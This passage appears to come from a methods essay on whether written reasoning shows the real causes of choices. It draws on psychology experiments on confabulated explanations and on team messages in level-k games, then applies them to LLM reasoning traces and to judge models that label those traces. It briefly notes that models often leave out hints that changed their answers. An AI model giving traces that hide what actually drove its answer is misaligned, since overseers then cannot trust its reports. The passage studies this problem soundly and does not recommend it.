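People also give plausible but incomplete accounts of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10 to 20 per cent.

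When the researchers asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them. A typical explanation was that Tide is the best-known detergent. A player might give the same reason for choosing a focal point. It may well have been true for some of the students, since about half of those who gave the expected words would have done so without the pairs. But it leaves out the influence of the word pairs, which the experiment had shown.

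In another experiment, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about some of these experiments made similar guesses about what would influence the participants. They concluded that people often explain their choices from general theories about what causes such choices, not from observing their own thinking. A language model has learned from many such explanations, so it could give the usual reason for naming a famous island even if that reason didn't influence its answer.

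*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes these findings, arguing that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate.

Ericsson and Simon argue that people can reliably say aloud what they are attending to while they work on a task. In their view, people make mistakes when an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, such as the cause of a choice, because they then have to infer the answer.

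A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before answering. But the theory that justifies trusting people who think aloud can't simply be applied to models. It is a theory of human short-term memory, in which the words express information that the person is already using. A model's trace is itself part of the input for its later calculations, and its activations contain much that never appears in the trace. Researchers should still follow Ericsson and Simon's broader advice and treat verbal reports as data that need an explanation, like response times or eye movements, without assuming that they are accurate.

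### Inferring depth of reasoning from messages

Economists have learned a good deal from what players write. *Out of your mind* (Burchardi and Penczynski, 2014) studied a game in which everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100 and the choice closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player should choose about 33 and a level-2 player about 22.

The players worked in teams of two. Each player sent their teammate a suggested number and a message supporting it. Both then made a final choice, and a computer picked one of the two choices at random. The message was each player's only way to influence their teammate, so they had a reason to explain their thinking. Burchardi and Penczynski could see from the messages where the reasoning started as well as where it ended. Almost 60 per cent of the higher-level players started from an average of exactly 50.

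*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 72 students. The 35 who revealed a belief about level-0 players expected an average of 57.6, close to the 55.3 in the original experiment. The 11 students whom coders classed as clearly level-0 suggested 49.8 on average, not significantly different from what the others expected.

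A second game showed how messages can help a researcher interpret choices. Ten boxes were in a row, numbered from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. Players received the number of the box they chose, plus a bonus of 20 if it was immediately to the left of the opposing team's box. If level-0 players choose 20, a level-1 player chooses 11, a level-2 player 12, and so on up to 19 at level 9. Many people chose 19, which would suggest an implausible nine steps of reasoning. But eight of the 31 people whose messages showed no strategic reasoning also suggested 19, so a researcher who saw only the choices might have mistaken them for the deepest thinkers in the experiment.

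This method assumes that writing a message doesn't change the choice it explains. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022), in *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, tested this assumption with 750 people and three tasks, and found no systematic effect on what people suggested before they heard from their teammate. By contrast, the two small models that did so well at Cat and Dog played much worse without written reasoning. A model's trace may therefore be more closely connected to its choice than a person's message, but it doesn't show what the model would have chosen without writing.

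The same sentence can also be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student. A student who explains two steps of reasoning in the number game has probably worked them out, unless they have studied the game. A model may have seen many explanations of this famous game in training, which makes it more likely to write the sentence even if it doesn't understand the game, and so lowers the likelihood ratio.

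### Checking the models that code traces

Researchers who collect thousands of traces often have another model sort them, as Ballestero and colleagues did. The procedure Wang and colleagues used to classify people's messages would also suit traces. Two coders independently read each message without seeing the suggested choice and recorded the lowest level of reasoning that would fit it. They then saw the choice and recorded the highest level that would fit both the message and the choice. They could leave an answer blank, and they met afterwards to resolve disagreements. Hiding the choice at first kept the coders from inferring deep reasoning from a vague message just because it came with a clever move.

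The percentage of labels on which a model and a person agree can be misleading. If each labels 90 per cent of traces "strategic" at random, they will agree on 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two coders agreed on 90 per cent of these traces, κ would be 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is only moderate.

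People can tell by reading whether a trace mentions the other player, so agreement with them is a reasonable check on a judge's labels for that question. But agreement is a poor check on labels for whether the passage affected the answer. Participants in the experiment by Levy and colleagues often agreed with each other and were still wrong, so a judge that matched them perfectly would have been wrong too. To check labels about influence, researchers have to compare them with the results of changing or rerunning the trace.

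Automatic measures of coherence have similar limits. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored traces by how often one sentence contradicted the next. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, this score did not correlate significantly with correctness or with any of their other measures. A sample of 28 could miss a modest relationship, but the result does not support treating a coherent trace as a sign of good reasoning. The paper also cites earlier work in which scores of this kind correlated with human judgments at 0.453 at most.

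### What a trace can support on its own

If a reader has the full text and knows the rules of the game, but has no other evidence, the trace can support these conclusions:

- **The model can produce this description.** It did so at least once, in response to this prompt.
- **The model made this error in writing.** If it writes that the surgeon knows the tailor's profession and the prompt states the opposite, the statement is wrong, whatever happened inside the model.
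- **The written argument does or does not justify the move.** The reader can check this by comparing the argument with the payoffs and with what each player knew.

It cannot support these:

- **This reasoning caused the choice.** The model might have made the same choice without it.
- **Nothing else caused the choice.** Models often leave out hints that changed their answers, and a habit from training may never appear in the text.
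- **A model that writes nothing does not understand the game.** Othello-GPT kept track of the board without writing a word of explanation.
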